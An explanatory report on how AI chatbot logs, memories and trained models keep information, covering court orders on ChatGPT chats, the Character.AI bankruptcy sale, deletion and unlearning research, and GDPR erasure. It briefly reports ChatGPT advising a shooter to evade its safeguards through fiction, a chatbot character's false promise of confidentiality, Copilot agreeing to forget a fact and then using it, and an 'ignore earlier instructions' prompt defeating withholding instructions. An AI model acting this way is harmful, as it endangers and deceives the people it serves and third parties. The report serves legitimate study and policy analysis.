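Like breach reports, these accounts exist only because someone noticed a problem and made it public, so they omit many harmless outputs and perhaps some of the worst ones. They would not include a support agent's false remark if the customer ignored it and the log was deleted after 30 days. They would also leave out a false note that made someone lose a job, because that person may not know the note exists.

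The Zurich archive preserves comments whether or not anyone complained about them, so it partly shows what ordinary reporting leaves out. 404 Media's first report quoted three of the more than 1,700 comments. Most of the others probably had few readers after discussion in their threads ended, until researchers used another language model to classify all 1,532 surviving comments.

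## Court records: chats preserved, disclosed and sold

When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within about a month. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to stop erasing most users' deleted chats. Courts have since made OpenAI hand chats to its opponents in lawsuits and ordered other chats released to the public, and one court is now considering the sale of a chatbot company's entire collection of chats. Court records are good evidence of these events because judges can penalise a company that misleads them, but like breach reports, they don't show how common such cases are.

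### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles, and that people use ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. Users' conversations could help prove or disprove the second claim.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep every conversation. On 12 May the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting chats. The next day, before OpenAI had replied, Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete.

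OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. If the furniture shop's agent had accused Tom Hale in June 2025 through the ordinary API, OpenAI would have had to keep the log after its usual 30 days, but if the shop had zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no log to keep.

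Wang was mainly concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those chats to hide it, which could bias any sample of the chats that remained. Suppose one chat in 10,000 copies a news article, and users delete half of those chats but only a tenth of all others. The rate in a sample of the remaining chats would be about 0.56 in 10,000.

OpenAI (2025) formally objected that the publishers had no evidence that users behaved this way. It already had tens of billions of chats to sample from, and it said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. It also pointed out that API customers cannot choose particular logs to delete early, so they could not have hidden anything. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the order disregarded the privacy of millions of people based on an unsupported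 assumption. It warned that companies can sell stored data, hackers can steal it and police can obtain it.

OpenAI's argument about the API seems right, and Wang's concern doesn't explain why she included those logs. The question is harder for consumer chats. A court can lift a preservation order later but can't recover erased evidence, which was a reason to keep the chats while the parties argued about them. But comparing deleted chats with the rest requires only a sample of the deleted ones. Three days after her order, Wang asked for proposals for such a comparison. She endorsed OpenAI's plan on 27 May but left the order in place while the parties worked on the plan.

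OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes two exceptions in Wang's order of 9 October: logs OpenAI had already saved would remain accessible, and it had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. On 22 October OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The period probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still awaiting erasure when the May order arrived. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

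OpenAI's privacy terms had always allowed for legal exceptions, so complying with the order did not strictly break its promise. But a user who deleted a chat in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, could no longer know when OpenAI would erase it.

The extra harm was probably small for most people, because the order greatly lengthened storage without letting many more people read the text. Another year of storage adds 0.02 units of harm at the rate assumed in the earlier worked example (0.02 exposures a year for a provider's log). This is about 12 times the log's original contribution but a fiftieth of the harm at the first reading.

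### The 20 million chats

The publishers also sought some of the chats through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side in a US lawsuit can ask the other for relevant material. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang rejected this and required a full sample of 20 million chats.

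If 99.994% of the sample is irrelevant, the publishers would receive 20 million conversations to find about 1,200 relevant ones. But under OpenAI's proposal, they would have had to trust their opponent's search to find every relevant chat, including paraphrases that share few words with an article.

OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing over the logs. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang considered the logs relevant and thought several safeguards protected users' privacy. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

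People could easily confuse this sample with the deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep in 2025. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It probably consisted mostly of chats that users had never deleted. The two orders also affected different customers:

| Product | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted text in mid-2025? | Could the 20 million include its chats? |
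|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later called Business | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| API | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention | No | No |

The publishers therefore could not obtain the shop's own API logs, but they could have obtained Priya Nair's chat if she had pasted the shop's reply into her personal ChatGPT account in 2024. Hale's name could have stayed in the text, as names could in the chats that Google's reviewers read.

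Removing too much from chats can make them useless as evidence. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 was so heavily redacted that it was allegedly "unusable". The publishers also allege that, before the Times sued, OpenAI had built a collection of about 78 million anonymised chats to check for copied text. If so, this was another derived copy. A user who deleted a chat would probably not have known about it, and OpenAI might have been unable to match the anonymised version to the user's account.

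In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Testing a later version might not reveal what the earlier one wrote, as with Air Canada's chatbot.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and for concealing, over two years, that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users (24matins, 2026, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government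 included, against New York Times*).

### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

The publishers wanted millions of chats to find out how often something happened, but the outcome of a case about a mass shooting may depend on one person's conversations.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the province's government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California.

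OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep the conversations sealed from the public. They cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. On 3 December District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of the request. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the reasons.

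US courts presume that the public can see what the parties file, so a company needs specific and compelling reasons to keep a filing secret. Corley found that OpenAI had none that justified sealing everything. News reports had already revealed many of the exchanges. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI referred too vaguely to Canadian privacy law and had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

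Corley allowed the parties narrow redactions. Conversations with practical advice on making explosives or other weapons will stay out of the release, and the parties have 14 days to discuss how to file them under seal. Corley did not allow them to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and how it responded is a central issue in the lawsuits. Corley ordered the release of the remaining documents on 8 December.

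The logs could support the negligence claim. The chats from the banned account may help establish what OpenAI knew in June 2025 and whether it should have called the police, and ChatGPT's replies may help establish whether the chatbot made the attack more likely. In the autumn the magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device the shooter had made, and had advised her on getting around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction. Without stored copies, the families would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of these exchanges.

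The families' lawyers could use the logs whether or not the public saw them, so the ruling mainly affects everyone else. Release could help parents and legislators judge how the chatbot behaved, but it could also expose anyone the shooter wrote about. Corley noted that no person or organisation in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in over a month. This is weak evidence that nobody has one, since people can't easily object to the release of text they have never seen. Hale would have the same difficulty if a court unsealed the shop's tickets in a lawsuit about something else.

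### Asking a chatbot for legal help

Chats can also become evidence against the person who wrote them. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a businessman accused of fraud had used Claude to work on his defence and then sent the resulting documents to his lawyers. The FBI seized them when it searched his home. Privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers, would have kept prosecutors from using them.

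Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged. A separate rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a case, but it did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Rakoff left open whether the answer might differ if they had.

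The ruling does not bind other courts, but if they follow it, a company could create evidence against itself by asking a chatbot about a mistake. Suppose the furniture shop's manager reads the accusation against Hale and asks a chatbot, "How much trouble are we in?" If Hale sues, his lawyers might be able to obtain both the question and the answer. Deleting the chat after Hale had threatened to sue could worsen the shop's position.

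### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company plans to sell all or most of its assets, including its users' conversations.

Some Character.AI characters had promised confidentiality. The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, quoted one as saying that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). That reply was a false output, since the character had no control over what the company did with the chat. It could have done more harm than most false outputs, because it may have persuaded people to reveal things that the company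 then stored.

In its written policy, the company told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed it to transfer their information if the business was sold. The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. The Trustee asked the company to disclose earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes.

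US bankruptcy law has a rule for such cases, which the privacy lawyer Kyle Miller explains in *The Increasing Need for Consumer Privacy Ombudsmen* (2025). It applies if a company has told customers that it won't transfer their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and if that policy is in force on the day it files for bankruptcy. The company can then sell the information in one of two ways:

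1. The sale is consistent with the policy.
2. The court approves the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it, and holding a hearing. The court must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

The rule dates from 2005 and has large gaps. It defines personally identifiable information as names, home and email addresses, home phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card numbers, so it covers the email address attached to a chatbot confession but not the confession itself. The rule also depends on the privacy policy in effect on the filing date, so a promise that a company withdrew a few months earlier may not count. Miller adds that nearly every online privacy notice now allows transfers in a sale, so a court could decide that it doesn't need an ombudsman. He argues that courts should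 often appoint one anyway, because newer state privacy laws are complicated and vary.

Character Technologies argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. Jones (2026) records in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson on 18 November.

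A few days later, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale would cover chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists or doctors. The chats come with users' profiles, internet addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The company had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, which means many of the minors' chats were kept after that service ended.

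The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats on to someone else. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to a change. Both could be right, since consumer protection law may impose duties that a sale contract leaves out. But a user who wanted a chat deleted might then have to persuade a regulator to act.

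At first nobody outside the company knew who was behind the leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed a day before Character.AI selected it. The company then named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors as the backer. The Trustee and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to the LLC as lead bidder, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, though this did not amount to approval of the sale.

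On 2 December, Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million.

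Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. This is a reasonable point, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. The company also says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18, which meets one of the states' main demands. But it can only exclude users it knows are under 18, so the data of a child who gave a false date of birth could still be transferred.

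The sale also includes the AI models, which the company says it trains on users' interactions, according to Jones. Leaving the minors' chats out of the sale would not undo that training. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data.

The sale still needs the court's approval. The hearing has been moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, so the court had not ruled as of 5 December. If the judge approves the sale, the company expects to complete it around 31 December. Until then, users can delete their accounts or download their data through Character.AI. Someone who tried the app once in 2023 and forgot about it is unlikely to do either, and people whom users described in their chats have no account to delete.

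## Tests of whether deletion removes the information

A Character.AI user who deletes an account before the sale has to trust the company that the chats are gone. Researchers have tested deletion more directly by giving an AI system made-up information, deleting that information and trying to recover it. They could often still recover it from what remained after the original record was deleted.

### A deleted message and its surviving summary

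Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested agents whose memory holds both messages and summaries of them. For each made-up user, they did the following:

1. They stored a message containing a secret code, along with some background facts.
2. A program wrote a summary of the stored messages.
3. They deleted the message with the code and checked that it was gone, but left the summary alone.
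4. They gave a model the remaining memory and asked for the code.

A matched agent went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the secret code. If that agent also produced the code, the model must have guessed it or found it somewhere else.

When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, gave the exact code for 136 of 200 users (68%). It did so for 64% of another 200 users, whose secrets and wording came from unfamiliar templates. The matched agents never produced a code. When the memory contained only separate messages and no summary, deleting the message worked every time.

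This failure is unsurprising because the "summary" was just the stored messages joined word for word. A real summary might have left the code out. But the team also found that the agent could recover a code without a complete copy of it. They split each code into a region, a word and a number, stored the three parts separately, and included a public rule for joining them. Although the full code appeared nowhere in memory, Qwen and two other small models, Mistral and Phi-3, reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

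When the team left out the number, no model recovered the full code, but the models still revealed the region in at least 66% of cases. The region would be enough for someone who only wanted to know where the user lived.

The furniture shop could have a similar problem. If it deletes the agent's reply to Priya Nair but keeps the note "driver removed for theft" and the order record naming Tom Hale as the driver, a later agent can reconstruct the accusation.

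A badly designed test can also miss surviving information. In one version, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero because the scoring program looked for the code in the wrong part of the reply. The code was in about three quarters of the replies.

### Deleting everything that came from a message

Saleh and colleagues' benchmark recorded which messages went into each summary. When the team deleted every summary that listed the secret message as a source and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages, recovery fell to zero in every setting they tested, because none of the text left for the model came from the secret message.

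This depends on a complete record of sources. If a summary's list of sources omits the message, the summary survives, and so does any copy an employee pasted elsewhere. Saleh and colleagues built the memory themselves and knew every source, so they treat this result as the best case.

They also tried a filter, which stopped the agent from saving the exact code again but left the existing summary in memory. A paraphrase could have passed the filter. Without it, a question about the secret could create a new copy, because the agent might save its answer. Qwen had recovered the code in 76 cases. In a new session, it gave the code again in 64 of them if it had not saved its answer, and in all 76 if it had. An employee who asks the shop's agent whether it still remembers the accusation could therefore make the problem worse.

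*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) looks at people who want to erase one message and keep the rest of a conversation. In one example, a user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed, but used the fact in a later answer because it was still in the chat history. In another, a user of Google's Gemini deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but other replies still revealed where the user lived.

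Ohrimenko's proposed system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model received when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message also deletes every reply that used it, every reply that used one of those replies, and so on. In an ordinary chatbot this could erase most of a conversation, because the model usually receives the previous reply as input when it writes the next one. DeLLM limits how much is deleted by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages.

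In one test, 100 made-up people each told the system ten facts and then asked it to forget one. With an ordinary memory, two small OpenAI models still correctly answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts. With DeLLM, both correctly answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% they got right by guessing with no memory. They also correctly answered every question about the other facts when using DeLLM.

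A simpler approach is to search for messages with a similar meaning and delete them. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, this method had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. A setting that deleted fewer messages kept accuracy at 86% but left 9% of the deleted facts recoverable.

DeLLM has a drawback too. In a separate test on long conversations between people, it answered fewer questions than the same models did when they received the whole conversation: 79% instead of 84% with one model, and 69% instead of 76% with the other. The five messages DeLLM selected sometimes didn't include the answer.

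### Clues that did not come from the deleted message

A record of where stored information came from doesn't help with clues that the user supplied independently. Someone who asks an assistant to forget "I live in Paris" may also have mentioned running beside the Seine, which also suggests where they live.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 fictional secrets that the assistant could work out from other messages. In one, a company hires a firm that belongs to its finance chief's wife. No single message reveals this, but one names the firm, another names its owner, and others connect the owner to the finance chief.

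After the team deleted the message that stated the secret, models could still work it out in 85% to 99% of cases when given all the surviving clues. The team then had a model find and delete ten more related messages, which left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable. On average, three well-chosen deletions would have been enough, but the search often missed the right messages because they used different words from the deletion request.

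The assistants usually failed to answer, which made deletion look more successful than it was. After the extra deletions, assistants with the simplest memory system gave the secret in about 8% to 11% of cases, but the surviving messages were enough to reveal it in 41% to 46%. A better search tool could later find what the assistant had missed.

False statements should be easier to remove in this respect. Nothing else in the shop's records implies that Hale stole a sofa, so the accusation can remain only in text that came from the agent's reply. The fact that he was at the dentist may be harder to remove, because someone could work it out from the staff rota and a message to his manager.

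### Asking an agent or a commercial product to forget

Many people would tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests on six memory systems, using 135 requests in synthetic conversations. No system fully satisfied more than two.

To meet this demanding standard, a system had to withhold the deleted information even when the questioner used tricks such as role play, and keep every unrelated fact in the test. But when the team used simpler, direct questions about the deleted information, the systems still responded correctly in only 7% to 41% of cases.

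Most of the systems had no way to act on a request to forget something. One kept the address and stored "please forget my address" as another message next to it. LangMem sometimes deleted information that nobody had asked it to remove, including a street address.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the deletion controls of five commercial products in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with 83 personal attributes, such as a medical condition or a recent promotion, and gave this information to free accounts, either in ordinary conversation or in pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this". They then deleted the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each attribute.

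The table shows how often direct questions revealed the information. The "before" figures come from accounts where the team had deleted the chats but the saved memories remained. The two figures for Replika, a companion chatbot, are approximate because they are calculated from the averages.

| Product | Ordinary chats: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
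| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | About 21% | 17.8% |

Deletion reduced disclosure in every product, but by very different amounts. Copilot's results are particularly odd because deletion barely changed disclosure from ordinary chats but nearly eliminated it from pasted text. The deletion may have failed on some accounts or taken longer than 48 hours. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the team could only delete its chats.

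The main weakness of this test is that Jarin and colleagues do not describe a matched account that had never received the information. Some of the disclosures could be guesses, especially for attributes with few possible values, such as relationship status. The team used unusual details to make guessing less likely, and some of what ChatGPT revealed, including ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, would be hard to guess. ChatGPT therefore probably retained some information for at least two days.

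Two days is well within the 30 days OpenAI allows itself for permanent deletion. But a chatbot that still uses a deleted fact in its answers is a more serious problem than a deleted record that remains unread on a server.

Users also can't pick out memories they can't see. After ordinary conversations, direct questions revealed an average of 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the products' memory pages listed.

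A model also computes internal values from a conversation as it reads. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed the values belonging to one exchange from a small Gemma model. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was only told to forget, but an attack could still detect that some of the records had been there. The exchange had already influenced values that the model computed later. Rerunning the model on the conversation without the exchange avoids this, and Ramesh found that editing the values was no faster.

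### Retraining, unlearning and output filters

Training leaves a similar trace in the model's parameters, but nobody can look up which numbers came from which text. A developer who wants a trained model to stop repeating the accusation against Hale has three main options.

Retraining means starting again with random parameters and training on all the data except the unwanted text. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes this as exact but often impractical, because each new deletion request would require another expensive training run. Retraining is exact only for the text the developer removes, so the retrained model could still learn the accusation from rewritten versions of Nair's caption.

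Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters of the existing model. A typical method trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while also training it on other text so that it stays useful. The aim is to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the unwanted text, with a small fraction of the computation that retraining requires.

An output filter blocks unwanted replies but removes nothing from the model, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still get the information. The shop could probably set one up in an afternoon to block replies that mention both Hale and theft. Most customers would then never see the accusation, but the filter might also block a reply saying that Hale had been cleared.

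Telling a model to withhold something has a similar weakness. *DUET* (2026) describes a test in which opening instructions stopped a model from answering questions about Harry Potter, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions largely defeated them. When the researchers trained the same behaviour into the model's parameters, the behaviour withstood that prompt.

### How unlearned information comes back

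Unlearning can fail when a company compresses the model afterward. Companies often use quantization, which stores parameters with less precision, to make a model cheaper to run. Suppose unlearning changes a parameter from 0.42 to 0.44. If the company then rounds every parameter to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that if this happens to enough parameters, the compressed model behaves more like the model before unlearning, and some of the suppressed knowledge can return.

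*QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression brought back more than 80% of the unlearned knowledge in some settings. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a model with eight billion parameters. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did no harm, but storing it in 4 bits brought back forgotten content. None of the seven methods combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit compression.

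Some other methods have better prevented forgotten text from returning after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) measured how well a model could still reproduce news articles it was supposed to have forgotten. 4-bit compression raised the score by 4.7 points, to only 5.8 out of 100. The score for answering questions about the articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, so the protection was weaker for facts than for exact wording. On books, neither score rose. *KUDA* (2026) found that its method allowed no consistent recovery of forgotten information at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful.

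Unlearned knowledge can also return after a little more training. Such a return is hard to interpret, because any capable model can learn the material from scratch. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore recommends giving the same extra training to a model that was never trained on the material. If the unlearned model recovers faster, it probably retained something. The comparison serves the same purpose as the matched agents in AfterDeleteBench.

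*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes fast recovery to existing methods mainly changing the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, since further training easily reverses those changes. Its method, which targets weaker patterns, reduced recovery. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined the internal activity of image classifiers after 12 kinds of unlearning and found that most of them suppressed the information without deleting it, though language models may differ.

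The strongest evidence that unlearning can work comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which used standard methods to make models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division. The models relearned these skills quickly. The researchers then trained a new model from random parameters to imitate the unlearned one, and it behaved the same way but relearned the skills much more slowly. They compared both with full retraining, which they treated as the gold standard.

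This probably works because the new model copies the old model's behavior, not its parameters, so it is less likely to pick up knowledge that the old model no longer displays. Subliminal learning can pass on hidden traits, which could undermine this approach, but the effect was much weaker when the two models didn't share a pretrained base.

Korean and arithmetic are broad skills that show up in many of a model's answers. A single sentence about a delivery driver might be easier to remove, since the model may barely have learned it. Its removal would also be harder to test, because the model might never have repeated the sentence even before the deletion.

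No general guarantee covers these methods. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that researchers still do not understand well how accurate most unlearning methods are, or to what extent anyone can certify that the data is gone.

### What deletion costs and what it guarantees

The table compares the main kinds of copy but does not cover whether the law requires anyone to delete them. None of these experiments tested backups or search indexes separately, so those rows are based on how such systems usually work.

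| Copy | How to remove the information | Cost | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Delete it and any duplicates, including saved checkpoints | Low | The record is gone, but summaries and replies based on it may remain |
| Backup | Wait for the next overwrite, or replace the backup | Low if the holder waits, high otherwise | The copy is gone after the last overwrite, unless someone restores it first |
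| Summary | Delete it and rebuild it from the remaining records | Some processing, plus a record of origins | No recovery in Saleh and colleagues' tests, if the record of origins is complete |
| Search index | Delete the entries for the record and for text based on it | Low | That index can no longer find the text, but the text may still exist |
| Agent memory | Delete the note and everything that came from it | Moderate, since the system must track origins from the start | Almost no recovery in Ohrimenko's main test, but independent clues can remain |
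| Model: retraining | Train again without the text | Very high | The text has no influence, but other copies in the data do |
| Model: unlearning | Adjust the parameters | Moderate | None in general; compression or further training may bring the information back |
| Model: output filter | Block certain replies | Low | None, because the information stays in the model |

Preparing for deletion is easiest when the shop first sets up its agent. Recording the source of each summary takes little effort then, but working it out two years later may be impossible.

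Real deletion could be easier or harder than in these tests. A made-up code is easier to recognise in a reply than an accusation, which people can paraphrase in many ways. Most of the models were also small. A larger model might be better at piecing clues together, but also at following a request to forget. When Xie and colleagues gave models the whole conversation with no separate memory system, one model responded correctly to 27% of direct questions about deleted information and another to 54%.

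The shop could use the method of matched agents to check whether deleting the note about Hale had removed the information. It should first turn off memory saving so that the test creates no new records. It could then ask its agent about late deliveries and put the same questions to a fresh copy that had never stored the note. If only the original agent mentioned theft, the shop would know that it had missed something. If neither did, the accusation might still be in a record that the agent's search had failed to find.

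## What deletion rights reach and where they stop

Tom Hale cannot run that test, because he has no access to the furniture shop's systems. He can only ask others to delete the accusation. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sometimes requires them to do so, and the UK has kept a nearly identical rule. The US has no general equivalent, though California gives its residents a narrower right and a federal law requires websites to remove intimate images quickly.

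### The GDPR's right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask a "controller" to delete personal data about them. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, here the shop. The companies that store its tickets and logs mostly act on its instructions, so Hale can send one request to the shop instead of tracking down every supplier. He can do this even though he never used the agent and its reply went to Priya Nair.

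He needs at least one of six grounds:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue.
- The controller has used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires deletion.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

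Hale would probably object to the shop's use of the accusation. He could also rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

Whether a record is inaccurate depends on what it is for. In a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice said that wrong answers do not make a script inaccurate, because its purpose is to record what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, the support ticket is an accurate record of what the agent told Nair. The agent's memory note, "driver removed for theft", is inaccurate because the agent treats it as a fact about Hale. Hale therefore has a much stronger claim to deletion of the note than of the ticket.

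The shop normally has a month to respond, or three months if the request is complex. The provider's ordinary log may well expire first.

If the shop deletes the data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it sent the data to about the deletion, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Hale can also ask who those recipients are. A controller that has made data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies removed. The shop sent its reply privately, so this duty would more naturally fall on Nair, who posted the screenshot.

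The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a guide from the Irish regulator, lists the exceptions. A controller can keep data that it needs for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or an official task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics
- legal claims

These exceptions cover only the data the controller needs. The shop could keep the ticket to defend itself against Hale, but it would struggle to justify also keeping the note for its agent.

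Hale may want the ticket kept too, as evidence. Article 18 lets him ask the shop to restrict the data, which means storing them without otherwise using them. For the ticket, this would suit him better than erasure.

### Outputs about nobody in particular

Personal data is information relating to an identifiable living person, even if the text does not name them. The memory note never mentions Hale, but anyone who can look up the order can work out who the driver was.

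If the shop's agent told customers that a flammable sofa was fireproof, it could endanger far more people than the remark about Hale did. Nobody could use Article 17 to remove that claim from all of the shop's records, because the right covers only personal data and the claim is about a sofa. A customer could ask the shop to delete her own conversation, since it reveals what she asked and bought, but the same answer would remain in everyone else's. Instructions for making a weapon also fall outside the right, because they aren't about a person.

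Companies cannot use the EU's right to erasure either. Wolf River Electric, the solar firm suing Google over its search summaries, would not have this right, though an employee named in a summary might.

### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The reply also gave his real home town and the correct number of sons. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

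The complaint relies on the accuracy principle rather than Article 17. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the reply and adjust the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine. Accuracy was probably the better ground, because deleting one stored reply would not prevent the model from generating a similar one.

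In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI argued that it could block data from appearing in response to certain prompts but could not correct it, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). noyb objects that the GDPR also applies to false data that a company holds but doesn't show to anyone.

ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after OpenAI added web search. OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search improves accuracy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also pointed to its online privacy centre, where people can request corrections or deletions.

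noyb is on firm ground about the saved conversation, which still existed when it complained. The model is a harder case. A language model can make up a story about someone precisely because it learned almost nothing about them, and then it may hold no false record to delete. noyb replies that OpenAI trains on users' chats by default, so the story could have entered a later model, and that only full retraining could rule this out.

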